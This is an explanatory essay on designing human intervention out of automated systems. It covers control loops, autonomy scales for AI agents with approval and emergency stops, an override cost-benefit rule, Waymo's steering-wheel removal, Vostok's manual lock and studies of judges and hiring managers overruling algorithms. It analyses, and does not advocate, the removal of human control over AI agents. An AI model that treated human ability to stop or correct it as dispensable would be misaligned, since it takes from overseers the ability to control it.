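# Designing people out of automated systems: the case for removing human intervention, and what happens when no one can step in

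## Control loops and the ways a person can act on them

On the evening of 31 March 2026, a driverless taxi belonging to Baidu, a Chinese internet company, stopped on an elevated ring road in Wuhan with a passenger, Lu Guanggu, inside. Lu could not move the car. Its doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because of the heavy passing traffic. A trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

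An automated system is a machine or program that carries out a task by itself once someone has started it. Examples include driverless taxis, autopilots, trading programs and the software that calculates welfare payments. Many such systems have a person who can step in, and engineers have disagreed for decades about whether to keep that person. Some developers want people out of the controls because people make mistakes, stop paying attention, or overrule a machine that was right. Their opponents reply that designers cannot foresee everything, and that if nobody can interrupt or correct a system, nobody can fix the problem when something unforeseen happens. The phrase "removing the human" blurs this dispute because it can describe several different changes to a system. Distinguishing those changes requires a few terms, starting with "control loop".

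### A loop, and a second loop around it

A control loop is the cycle in which a system senses a state, decides what to do, acts, and senses the result. A household thermostat runs one of the simplest. Suppose someone sets it to 20 degrees Celsius. When its sensor reads below 19.5, the thermostat turns the heater on. The room warms, and when the reading passes 20.5, the thermostat turns the heater off. Between those two temperatures it leaves the heater as it is, so that the heater does not switch on and off every few seconds. The cycle can run for years without anyone touching the thermostat.

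Suppose someone puts a lamp on the shelf just under the thermostat. The lamp warms the sensor to 23 degrees, so the heater stays off while the rest of the room cools to 15. The loop is working as designed, but the sensor reading no longer describes the room. A person has to notice the cold, work out the cause, and move the lamp.

A person supervising an automated system also senses, decides and acts, but acts on the machine. In this arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, the machine handles the moment-to-moment work while the person sets its goals, checks on it and occasionally steps in. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (Xu, Dainoff and colleagues, 2021) describes the same shift in the cockpit. The autopilot has moved pilots from controlling the aircraft directly to supervising the automation, but pilots must still take over at once in abnormal situations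 that the autopilot's designers did not provide for.

The outer loop, which includes the person, is slow. The occupant of a cooling room has an hour or more to notice the change, but a car crash is over too quickly for anyone to respond. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, groups airbags with anti-lock brakes and pacemakers as devices that leave no time for human intervention, and calls for extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring instead. People still do a great deal of work on an airbag before and after a crash.

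### Seven things a person can do

A person may hold any of at least seven powers over a control loop.

| Power | What the person does | With a home heating system |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Agrees to an action before it happens | Presses a button each time before the heater can light |
| Watch | Follows the system's actions, live or from a record | Reads the display, or last month's log |
| Stop | Ends an action or halts the whole system | Switches the heater off |
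| Correct | Changes a setting or an input while the system keeps running | Moves the lamp, or raises the target temperature |
| Take over | Does the system's job by hand | Turns the heater on and off as needed |
| Repair afterwards | Undoes the result or makes it good | Mends a pipe that froze |
| Appeal | Asks someone with authority over the system to change a decision | Writes to the landlord who chose the temperature |

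An intervention is any human act that changes what an automated system is doing, including stopping it, correcting it and taking over from it. An override is a narrower kind of intervention that replaces the machine's decision with a person's. Moving the lamp is an intervention but hardly an override, since the thermostat still controls when the heater runs. Running the heater by hand is both. Watching is neither, but someone who has not been watching can make little use of most of the other powers.

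Each power also comes in stronger and weaker forms. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveys AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions with software tools. For each agent, it records which actions need the user's explicit approval, whether one approval covers everything that follows, and whether the user can revoke it. Approving a week of actions in advance is a much weaker power than deciding on each one. The survey also distinguishes watching an agent in real time from reading a record of its actions later, and it lists emergency stops separately.

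Keeping these entries separate makes sense because a system can offer one power without the next. A bank customer may have to approve a transfer but be unable to reverse it afterward. In flash crashes, the sudden collapses in stock prices that high-frequency trading programs have caused, billions of dollars can be lost in a few minutes, too quickly for much deliberation. But Shneiderman notes that managers with adequate logs of the trades can often repair the damage.

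Anyone proposing to remove the human needs to specify which of the human's powers to remove. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sets out a five-level scale that separates some of these powers. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent consults when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise get involved. Moving an agent from level 4 to level 5 therefore removes the user's power to approve actions but keeps the power to stop the agent.

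Two later works that use the scale omit the off switch when they summarize it. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents by risk, the level 5 user "only has the ability to monitor". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* summarizes level 5 as "no means for user involvement", although the survey's separate entry for emergency stops makes up for the omission. Anyone who read only the summaries would think level 5 meant an agent that nobody can stop, which is much more worrying than one with an off switch. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much autonomy software developers are willing to give AI, uses a scale with a similar gap. Its level 4 gives the developer an optional veto, but its level 5 has "minimal human involvement", which leaves it unclear whether the developer keeps a veto.

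### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons often use three shorter terms, which have spread to other fields. A person is in the loop if the system needs that person's approval for each action, on the loop if the person watches and can step in, and out of the loop if the person has no part while the system runs.

Definitions of "out of the loop" differ. In War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, the term means that people are unable to intervene in a machine's operation. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, describes people as altogether absent from the process. People can be absent and still be able to intervene. Nobody is supervising the thermostat in an empty house, for example, but anyone who walks in can still use the switch on the wall. Even a person who is wholly out of the loop while the system runs may be able to repair the result afterwards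 or appeal against it.

Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* explains "on the loop" with a weapon that can fire without human approval while a person keeps the power to stop future firing. Stopping the weapon prevents the next shot but has no effect on one already in the air. Whether this control is adequate depends on how much harm a single action can do before anyone reacts.

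None of these terms measures how clever a machine is. Just Security lists mines and trip wires with toasters and old mechanical thermostats as "automatic" devices, the simplest kind, yet a buried mine is completely outside any person's control loop. The confusion arises because "autonomous" has two uses. War on the Rocks uses it to describe the machine's relationship to a person, while Xu and colleagues reserve it for AI systems with some humanlike cognitive abilities, which may cope with situations their designers did not fully anticipate. A machine could be autonomous in one sense but not the other. Anyone who argues that nobody needs to be able to stop a system because it is very capable therefore has to explain why its capability makes that unnecessary.

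DiNapoli thinks the loop idea helped with simple, linear systems but has outlived its usefulness as systems have grown more complex. People do seem to rely on it too heavily. If a person is in the loop, we know that someone approves the system's actions, but not whether that person can also halt them, how long there is to decide, or whether anyone can undo a mistake. The terms are still useful for describing a person's role while the system is running.

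*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an MIT technical report on the remote control of undersea vehicles, sets out an older and finer scale with ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts first and informs the human afterwards. At level 10 it decides everything and acts on its own, "ignoring the human". The newer scales for AI agents belong to the same tradition.

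Shneiderman objects that a single ladder of automation levels makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He plots the two on separate axes, so a device can score high on both. People who use elevators and cameras, for example, rely on a good deal of automation and still think of themselves as operating the device. According to Shneiderman, Sheridan was surprised by how seriously others took the published levels. The ladder also leaves out repair and appeal, because it covers only the steps from a suggestion to a report that the action is complete.

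### Limits, fallback states and recourse

Designers can also build in limits on what the operator can do. A hard limit cannot be exceeded. Shneiderman gives two examples that fit, although he does not use the term: train-control systems that prevent drivers from taking curves at high speed, and ignition interlocks that keep a car from starting when the driver's breath contains too much alcohol. A soft limit can be exceeded with deliberate effort. For example, an accelerator pedal might stiffen at the speed limit but give way to a firm push. Both kinds guard against carelessness, but only a soft limit lets a driver go faster when there is a good reason to.

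Even a hard limit constrains only the people who use the system. An engineer with access to the software can change the limit, but that takes far longer than the few seconds a driver might have.

A system also needs a fallback state, which is the condition it enters when it cannot continue, such as stopping or handing control to a person. If the thermostat's sensor fails, the designer may have set the heater to switch off. That is harmless in May but may freeze the pipes in January. Leaving the heater on can also be dangerous. Whoever chooses the fallback must judge in advance which outcome will be less bad, without knowing when the sensor will fail. Handing control to a person avoids that guess, but requires someone who is present, attentive and able to do the job.

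Stopping is an appealing fallback for vehicles, but it matters where the vehicle stops. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reported that the Wuhan taxis lost contact with Baidu's servers and halted where they were under a "minimum risk strategy". Baidu had not disclosed the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Stopping can also cause problems in software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists, as an open question for its top level, what happens after the user presses the emergency off switch. An agent that stops halfway through reorganizing a company's files may leave the company worse off than if it had finished or never begun.

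Recourse is a way of stopping, correcting or undoing an automated action that works in the time available. The last condition can be written as an inequality:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the remedy to take effect < time until the harm is permanent

In the cold house, the occupant might need an hour or two to act, while the harm might take a winter's night to become permanent, so the occupant has recourse. An airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second, several times faster than a person can react, so the driver has no recourse once the crash begins. With the trading programs, recourse depends on the remedy. People may be too slow to stop the bad trades, but an exchange can cancel trades later, so the harm takes longer to become permanent and people may still be able to repair it.

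A control can exist without helping the person who needs it. An emergency button provides no recourse if the call does not connect, as Lu described to City News Service in *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. An appeal that takes six months is recourse against a mistaken tax bill, because the government can refund the money with interest, but it offers very little to a family that loses its home in the second month.

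### Who is left when the operator goes

In these debates, "the human" usually means the operator, who runs or watches a system in use. The designer built the system and chose its sensors, limits and fallback state before it was switched on. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial plants, observed that a designer may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and therefore as someone to eliminate. A designer who acts on that view removes the operator's judgment, but the system still depends on judgments the designer made months or years earlier.

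Other people also have a stake in the system. A maintainer repairs and updates it. A passenger depends on it from the inside, often with no controls within reach. An affected outsider never chose to use it, such as the driver in the next lane, the tenant in the cold apartment, or the stranger who receives an email from somebody's AI agent. Scales that describe only a "user" and an agent leave out these outsiders, even though they may bear most of the harm.

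These people have unequal powers. A maintainer can correct almost anything, but rarely at the moment the correction is needed. A passenger may be able to request a stop but not choose where the vehicle stops. Outsiders can generally only appeal, and they must first find out whom to ask. A system without an operator still has all of these people around it, but none of them gains the operator's powers unless someone builds controls that provide them.

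## The argument for removing people because they interfere

Elevators once had human operators, who moved the car between floors with a lever. In an April 2019 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk*, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla argued that nobody would now trust "some random person" with that lever, because automatic elevators are much safer. Musk expected cars to go the same way. By the end of 2020 at the latest, he predicted, letting a human intervene would make a Tesla less safe. Tesla's cars still needed a supervising driver when that date passed, but the argument does not depend on the date. Laid out in full, it has five premises:

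1. The machine decides correctly far more often than it errs.
2. The person who can override it often cannot tell a wrong decision from a right one.
3. Overriding a right decision does harm.
4. Over many decisions, that harm exceeds the harm people prevent by catching the machine's errors.
5. Nothing milder than taking away the person's controls would fix the problem. Training, clearer displays and soft limits would all fall short.

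If all five conditions hold, the developer should take the controls away. Elevators nearly meet them. A passenger with a lever could strand the car between floors and would gain almost nothing from having it. Even so, passengers can hold the doors open and press an alarm button.

The first premise is the easiest to defend, but it does little to show that people should be removed. Even if a machine errs only once in a thousand decisions, a person who catches half of those errors improves the results, provided that they do no damage the rest of the time. The fourth premise is that people do more damage than good, which depends on how many errors they correct and how many they introduce.

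### When an override pays

Suppose a machine makes a decision and a person has the power to override it. Let *a* be the chance that the machine is wrong. Let *d* be the chance that the person then rescues the situation, and *R* the loss that the rescue avoids. Let *f* be the chance that the person overrides the machine when it is right, and *H* the loss that this causes. On average, each decision brings a saving of *a·d·R* from rescues and a cost of *(1 − a)·f·H* from wrong overrides. Allowing overrides therefore pays when

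a·d·R > (1 − a)·f·H

The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real system: *a* = 0.001, *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.01. Over 100,000 decisions, the machine makes 100 errors, and the person corrects 50 of them. The person also wrongly overrides 999 of the machine's 99,900 correct decisions. About 95 percent of the overrides are therefore mistakes, even though the person leaves 99 percent of correct decisions alone. This happens because the machine's correct decisions far outnumber its errors.

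If a rescue prevents exactly as much harm as a wrong override causes, removing people is better, because it avoids 0.00999 units of expected harm while keeping their access avoids 0.0005. If a rescue prevents 100 times as much, keeping access is better, by 0.05 to 0.00999. The break-even ratio is about 20. Stopping a slow shuttle bus for no reason might delay its passengers by a minute, while failing to stop it might kill a pedestrian, so the ratio is enormous. The ratio is much lower for swerving at highway speed, because an unnecessary swerve can kill as easily as a failure to swerve.

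The table varies the same illustrative numbers, with *H* set to 1.

| Case | a | d | f | R | Saving | Cost | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal losses | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.00999 | Remove |
| Rescues worth 100 times as much | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.00999 | Allow |
| The same, with a machine that errs a tenth as often | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | Remove |
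| That better machine, with a tenth as many wrong overrides | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.0010 | Allow |

The third row shows Musk's argument that, as the machine improves, a person who once helped becomes a liability without getting any worse at the job. The fourth row shows the reply to it. If a designer can make wrong overrides rarer, perhaps by requiring a firm push or a second button, letting people intervene can again be better than removing them, and the fifth premise is then false.

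Engineers have reasoned this way for decades. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives an expected-value test for whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The test requires each one's rate of missed failures and false alarms, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and the chance of a failure. The chance of a failure is often the hardest to estimate, and a designer who estimates it from tests will miss whatever the tests left out.

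The arithmetic applies to any overrider, human or not. In *When Does Test-Time Physical Diagnosis Pay?* (2026), a program chose between two candidates for a physical task, and a separate rule could switch its choice. A broad version of the rule switched 234 of 1,440 decisions, and 188 of those switches turned a right decision into a wrong one. A narrower version raised accuracy from 0.91 to 0.95 on a separate set of 720 decisions, but it used information about how each attempt had turned out, which nobody would have beforehand. An override is likely to help when whoever makes it has information that the first decision-maker lacked. The occupant of the cold house, for example, could feel what the thermostat's sensor missed.

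Making overrides harder also does not necessarily make them better. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) examined helpers that could replace an AI model's majority answer once enough of their own attempts agreed. Requiring more agreement made overrides rarer, but it did not consistently raise the share of overrides that corrected an error. The argument in the fourth row of the table depends on a designer being able to block bad overrides without blocking good ones, which the designer would have to show for each control.

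Whether the pilot or the computer should decide can also change from one second to the next. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) analyzes an engine failure during an airliner's takeoff run. Below a certain speed, called V1, the crew should abort. At or above V1, they should take off and make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to recognize the alert, work out what it means, decide, and begin to slow down. Inagaki's model allows for false alerts and for pilots who misread the situation, and it calculates the expected loss from leaving the decision to the pilot or to the computer. Inagaki proved that neither should always decide. The pilot should decide far below V1, and the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. In between, it depends on the circumstances.

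### Four complaints about people

"People interfere" can mean that they make mistakes under pressure, stop watching, override a machine that is right, or deliberately misuse their control. These problems call for different remedies, and only some are reasons to take a control away.

**Acting wrongly under pressure.** Waymo's *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017), a safety report from Google's sister company for driverless cars, opens with the claim that 94 percent of American crashes involve human error. That figure leaves out the crashes that drivers avoided, and it concerns people who were driving, whereas the dispute is about people who supervise a machine. In the experiments reported in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), participants learned how accurate an automated car was and then decided whether to follow its suggestions. When they had enough time, their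 results came close to the best they could have achieved, given how they themselves valued the gains and losses. Poor performance under pressure is therefore a reason to leave split-second decisions to the machine, but a much weaker reason to stop someone from redirecting a car that has been stationary for ten minutes.

**Failing to watch.** Someone who has stopped paying attention will rarely rescue the system, so a designer should not count on that person as a backup. But a sleeping passenger doesn't override anything either. In the rule, *d* and *f* fall together, and if both reach zero, access does no harm. Suppose that inattention cuts both to a tenth of their values in the table's second row. The harm that access prevents falls to 0.005 and the harm it causes falls to about 0.001, so keeping access is still better. Inattention supports removing a control only when it leads to bad interventions,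 as when a passenger wakes with a start and grabs the wheel, which is unlikely to help and quite likely to do harm.

People also vary in how well they monitor automated systems. Fridman, the podcast's host, told Musk that his group at MIT had reviewed about 18,900 times drivers disengaged Tesla's Autopilot, and that the drivers seemed to have stayed alert enough to take over in time. He acknowledged that these drivers were a small subset. Musk replied that the question would soon be moot.

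The complaint that people override a machine that is right bears directly on *f* and gives the best support for removing a control. Testing it still requires counting the errors people prevent by overriding as well as the ones they cause. Frequent overriding alone doesn't show that people are wrong to override. Judges often depart from software that predicts reoffending, and the review *Man and machine* (2026) finds that such software has at most a very modest effect on their decisions, but a judge who departs from it may be right. There are also remedies other than removing the control. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives upper and lower thresholds for how inclined a person should be to override a robot, given the drawbacks of switching control. The suggested remedy for someone who stays above the upper threshold is to build that person's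 trust in the robot. For someone below the lower threshold, the remedy is to alert the person or make switching easier.

Better displays will not stop a drunk driver who ignores warnings or a passenger who wants to cause a crash. The natural remedy is to restrict access with a key, a password or a breath test. Removing the car's controls altogether also works against both people, but whoever can change the software can still misuse the system. One malicious engineer could affect every car in a fleet, rather than the single car a malicious passenger could affect.

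### Google takes out the steering wheel

Google's car project, which later became Waymo, is the best-known example of a developer removing controls because of what people failed to do with them. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) says full autonomy was not always the plan. In the fall of 2012, the project lent its self-driving Lexus cars to volunteers from elsewhere at Google for the freeway part of their commute. They drove to the freeway and merged by hand, settled into a lane, and switched the system on. The team told them to pay attention the whole time and be ready to take over at any moment. The volunteers signed forms promising to do so, and they knew cameras would record them.

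People who tested Google's self-driving car loved it. One woman said she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But one man, wanting to charge his phone, turned around at 65 miles per hour to look for his laptop in the back seat. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Arab News, 2017) describes videos that Waymo showed reporters in October 2017 and dated to 2013. In them, people napped, put on makeup and fiddled with their phones at up to 56 miles per hour. That June, two former Google engineers had told a reporter that employees climbed into the back seat, climbed out of an open window, and kissed while the car was moving. A Waymo spokesman disputed their account, which the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette carried, but confirmed the search for the laptop.

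The team considered ways of keeping drivers engaged, but the time drivers needed to take back control was discouraging. Waymo cites a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and a study for the American road-safety regulator in which some took up to 17 seconds. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 1,600 feet in 17 seconds. A driver who takes the wheel must then work out what the surrounding traffic is doing, and by that point it may be too late to act.

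In May 2014 Google announced a two-seat prototype with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal, "because they don't need them", according to its post *Just press go*. The car would have buttons to start and stop, and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. Chris Urmson, who directed the project, described the alternative to removing the controls as "debugging the human". "People would trust the technology more than it was ready to be trusted," he told reporters, according to Popular Science's *A World Without Steering Wheels is Google's Best Idea Yet*. Instead of working on that problem, the team chose to go straight to a car that needed no driver.

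The first prototypes on public roads had steering wheels anyway. Langley reports in *Google removed its car steering wheel because you can't be trusted* that California's motor vehicle department asked for one during road tests. Urmson (2015) announced in *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes* that trained safety drivers would ride along that summer with a removable wheel and pedals.

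Astro Teller, who ran Google's experimental division, gave the fullest explanation at a conference in March 2015. Engadget's *Google ditched the steering wheel because people are unreliable* (2015) quotes Teller as saying that people were not a "reliable backup". In a longer version in Scientific American's *Why Some of Google's Coolest Projects Flop Badly*, Teller says the team had to make this "hyper-clear to ourselves" and that the only way to do so was to build a car without the controls.

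That argument is stronger than it may seem, and it concerns the engineers more than the commuters. The decision rule treats the machine as fixed, but engineers may build a worse machine if they expect a driver to catch its failures. By 2017 Waymo's vehicles had backup steering and braking, and a second computer that could bring the car to a safe stop if the main one failed. If removing the wheel led the team to build those things, it made the car safer. But a wheel in the finished car would not necessarily make it more dangerous, because a company can design its brakes as though nobody will help and still leave a way for someone to help.

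The commuter trial cannot settle that question, because its evidence was about inattention. The laptop, the naps and the makeup all show a low *d*, but none of these accounts describes a commuter seizing the wheel from a car that was driving properly. John Leonard, an MIT engineer, told the same June 2017 reporter that "the notion that a human can be a reliable backup is a fallacy". He had also collected examples of driving situations that the best automated systems could not handle. Together, these two points could equally support the conclusion that the cars were not ready.

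Google did have evidence about people who were watching. Fortune (2016) reported that its test drivers had taken control for safety reasons 69 times in one reporting period. Google replayed each event in a simulator and concluded that the driver had prevented the car from touching another object in 13 of them. The software would have been at fault in 10 of those 13. The other 56 takeovers, about four in five, were not needed to avoid a contact. Even so, the test drivers look well worth having, because taking over for a moment usually does little harm and a collision can do a great deal. The need for them was shrinking, though, since only five of the 13 came from the 370,000 miles the cars drove in 11 months of 2015.

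John Krafcik, who became chief executive in 2015, told the story again to reporters in 2017. "It's hard to take over because they have lost contextual awareness," he said of the commuters. He added that the company had dropped the idea of a human backup within a couple of days of the napping incident. By then, passengers in Waymo's minivans could no longer take over the driving, but they had one button to start the ride and another to ask the car to pull over. Given the evidence from the trial, this was a sensible choice, because a distracted passenger is badly placed to steer through traffic but may still know that something is wrong and that the car should stop.

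### The lock on Vostok

Half a century earlier, the designers of the Soviet Vostok spacecraft had also distrusted the person on board, but they locked the manual controls and put the code to unlock them on the spacecraft. Vostok flew automatically when it carried Yuri Gagarin into orbit on 12 April 1961. According to Gerovitch's *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*, its control panel had four switches, compared with 56 in the American Mercury capsule. In an emergency, a cosmonaut could do two things by hand: turn the spacecraft to the correct angle and fire the rocket that slowed it for descent. Konstantin Feoktistov, one of the leading designers, told the cosmonauts that automatic systems would do all the work "in order to avoid any accidental human errors".

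Before Gagarin's flight, no one had been in orbit, so no one knew how it would affect a person's mind. Nine days before the launch, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev asked at a meeting of the Party leadership how well a cosmonaut would work in orbit and whether he would stay mentally stable. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, had to give personal assurances. Korolev wanted Gagarin to look at the equipment but not touch it. The designers put a digital lock on the manual system for orienting the craft before reentry, in case the cosmonaut lost his self-control.

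The designers considered sending the combination up by radio in an emergency, but eventually put it in a sealed envelope inside the capsule. *Red Star in Orbit*, an older history, gives the sensible reason that a radio failure seemed more likely than an autopilot failure, so Gagarin might have been unable to get the code from the ground when he needed it. The book also reports that Vostok's autopilots had already broken down twice. According to the book, the doctors wanted the code kept on the ground. But in Gerovitch's account, the doctors were not pressing for automation, and the leading physician, Vladimir Yazdovskii, wanted Gagarin to have more to do.

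The lock was a clever soft limit that addressed the fear of a disturbed pilot without leaving him helpless. A calm person could open an envelope and enter a few digits, while someone in a panic presumably could not. The lock was meant to reduce *f* a great deal and *d* only slightly.

Some of Gagarin's colleagues thought even this small delay was too long. The Moscow Times (2011) recounted that Oleg Ivanovsky, who worked on the spacecraft, was too nervous to rely on the envelope. Gerovitch notes that two people separately told Gagarin the combination before launch so that he would not waste time opening the envelope. Gagarin's flight did not test the arrangement, but cosmonauts on later Vostok missions tried the manual orientation system and found they could use it.

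In March 1965, Pavel Beliaev and Alexei Leonov were preparing to return to Earth in Voskhod 2, a redesigned Vostok, when the automatic system shut down working engines because an error in its mathematical model led it to treat them as faulty. The automatic controls would not fire the descent rocket unless the craft was correctly oriented, so the two men could have been stranded in orbit. Ground control told them to orient the craft by hand.

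The designers had thought this so unlikely that they had moved the sight and hand controller to the side of the cabin to make room for other equipment. To reach them, Beliaev had to take off his helmet and lie across both seats while Leonov held him down so that he would not float in front of the sight. They then had to return to their seats to balance the craft before firing the rocket. The delay carried them past their landing site and into a forest, where they spent two nights in the snow. The rescue worked, but the cabin layout had made it much harder than necessary. The value of *d* depends partly on the design, so when people perform badly with neglected manual controls, that is weak evidence about their abilities.

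### Cost, speed and scale

Fear of human error explains the lock on Vostok but not why the spacecraft was automatic. In 1958 Feoktistov's group was competing for approval with designers of an unmanned spy satellite. It won over the military by promising that its piloted craft could also serve as a spy satellite, which meant that Vostok had to be able to fly without a crew. Gerovitch recounts that some officials were suspicious and asked who would talk over the satellite's radio. The designers of Soyuz, the next generation of Soviet spacecraft, gave further reasons for automation: tests without a crew were quicker and cheaper, and cosmonauts would need less training.

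Inagaki describes two common ways of dividing work between people and machines that have little to do with human error. Under "economic" allocation, designers automate a task when that costs less than hiring someone. Under "leftover" allocation, they automate everything they can and give people the rest. Designers also remove people for speed, since a trading program that waited for approval would lose the trade, and for scale, since a taxi company that needs a driver or supervisor for every car cannot grow faster than it can hire. The designer Bainbridge describes, who regards the operator as someone to eliminate, may want to save on wages as much as to prevent mistakes.

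These reasons are legitimate, and some benefit the public. Waymo also wanted to help people who cannot drive, and a steering wheel is no use to a blind passenger traveling alone. But such benefits have to be weighed against any loss of safety, and they are not evidence that there is no loss.

Musk has recently emphasized efficiency. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, opened for public rides in part of Austin, Texas, in September 2026, according to Wilson's *Tesla Cybercab launches as autonomous Robotaxi* (2026). Musk wrote that the car was built for "maximally efficient autonomous operation" in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla Cybercab Has No Steering Wheel or Pedals* (2026). In November he announced a Model Y without a steering wheel that would carry six or seven people, according to Potter's *Elon Musk Is Planning A Tesla Model Y With No Steering Wheel*.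 A car without a wheel may be cheaper and roomier, but whether it is safer depends on how often passengers would have used the wheel well or badly.

One way to separate the motives is to ask whether the developer would still remove the person if the person cost nothing. Brad Ideas' *Waymo deploys with no human safety driver oversight* argued along these lines in 2017, when Waymo took the safety driver out from behind the wheel. It argued that Waymo had so much money that it did not need to save on wages. That is evidence of Waymo's sincerity, though a company with plenty of money today may still be planning for a fleet it could not afford to staff.

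A developer with a real safety case should be able to count both the times people prevented harm by intervening and the times they wrongly overrode the system, as Google could for its test drivers. It should also justify removing each control separately, because the argument for removing a steering wheel does not apply to a button that asks the car to pull over. If a company removes that button too, it needs to show that unnecessary stops do more harm than the necessary ones prevent.

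## Studies and accidents in which human intervention did harm

Google could replay its test drivers' takeovers in a simulator to see which ones had prevented a collision, but a judge's decision to jail someone can't be checked this way. If a judge overrules a program that recommended release, the defendant stays in jail, and no one finds out whether the program was right. Economists have found a way around this problem, and their results are some of the best evidence that people often overrule machines badly.

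### Judges who overrule a bail program

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. A program scored each defendant on both risks and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled it in 18 percent of cases, rejecting 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain.

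A lenient judge may see more misconduct than a strict one simply because he or she releases riskier people, so the economists compared each judge with the program at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85 percent of defendants, they compared those defendants with the 85 percent whom the program rated safest. The judge had jailed some of the people the program would have released, so the economists had to estimate what they would have done if released. The court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The economists plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against the judge's release rate, then extended the line to an imaginary judge who releases everyone.

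Judges' overrides of the program raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the program, and 69 percent did worse than if they had picked defendants at random, although the second estimate has a standard error of 14 points. The averages suggest how judges could do worse than random. Of the defendants they released, 15.9 percent went on to miss court or get arrested, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everybody had been released. If that estimate is right, the defendants they jailed would have been less likely, on average, to miss court or get arrested than those they released.

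The 90 percent figure is the share of judges whose overrides made things worse on balance, not the share of overrides that were wrong. Even those judges must have been right some of the time.

The other 10 percent of judges beat the program. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference seems to be how they used information that the program lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offense while on release, they became more likely to jail other defendants who were low-risk.

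A court that wanted to let only the good judges override the program would have trouble identifying them. Skill did persist, since a judge's record in the first half of the cases predicted the second half fairly well, but most estimates for individual judges were too noisy to show who was good. Public pressure doesn't separate good judges from bad ones either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed the program's advice to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

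These judges usually decided from a written report, before a video hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes. A judge who barely speaks to the defendant has few chances to learn anything the program missed. The results are therefore strong evidence against quick overrides based on a written report, but weaker evidence against overrides made after a proper hearing.

Overrides can also be unfair when they are not especially frequent. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Kentucky overrode a program's recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The state had introduced the program as a bail reform, but it widened the racial gap in releases and did not increase releases overall.

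### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hiring managers read résumés and interview people, so they have a better chance of learning something useful. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) followed 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-center work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. New hires stayed about 25 percent longer after a firm adopted the test. Longer stays matter because the median worker in these jobs leaves after 99 days, having spent the first several weeks in paid training.

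The economists counted an exception whenever a manager passed over a green applicant for a yellow one, or either for a red one. After testing began, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires, and on average they made 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who quit sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate was associated with workers staying about 6 percent less time.

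Managers may have passed over green applicants because that month's group was weak. To test this, the economists looked at green applicants who were passed over but hired in a later month. These workers stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference too small to be sure of. They stayed about 14 percent longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, a clearer difference. Exceptions didn't seem to bring in faster workers, either, at the six firms that recorded output per hour.

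The data don't record who turned down an offer, so some of the exceptions may have been second choices. The result held in months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes that explanation less likely. Still, the study did not randomly assign managers different amounts of freedom to overrule the test. The test lengthened workers' stays while managers still made the final decision, and the study did not try hiring without managers. It therefore supports giving managers a score and perhaps capping their exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues add that a manager's judgment may be more useful in skilled jobs, where the tasks are more complex.

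### The broken leg

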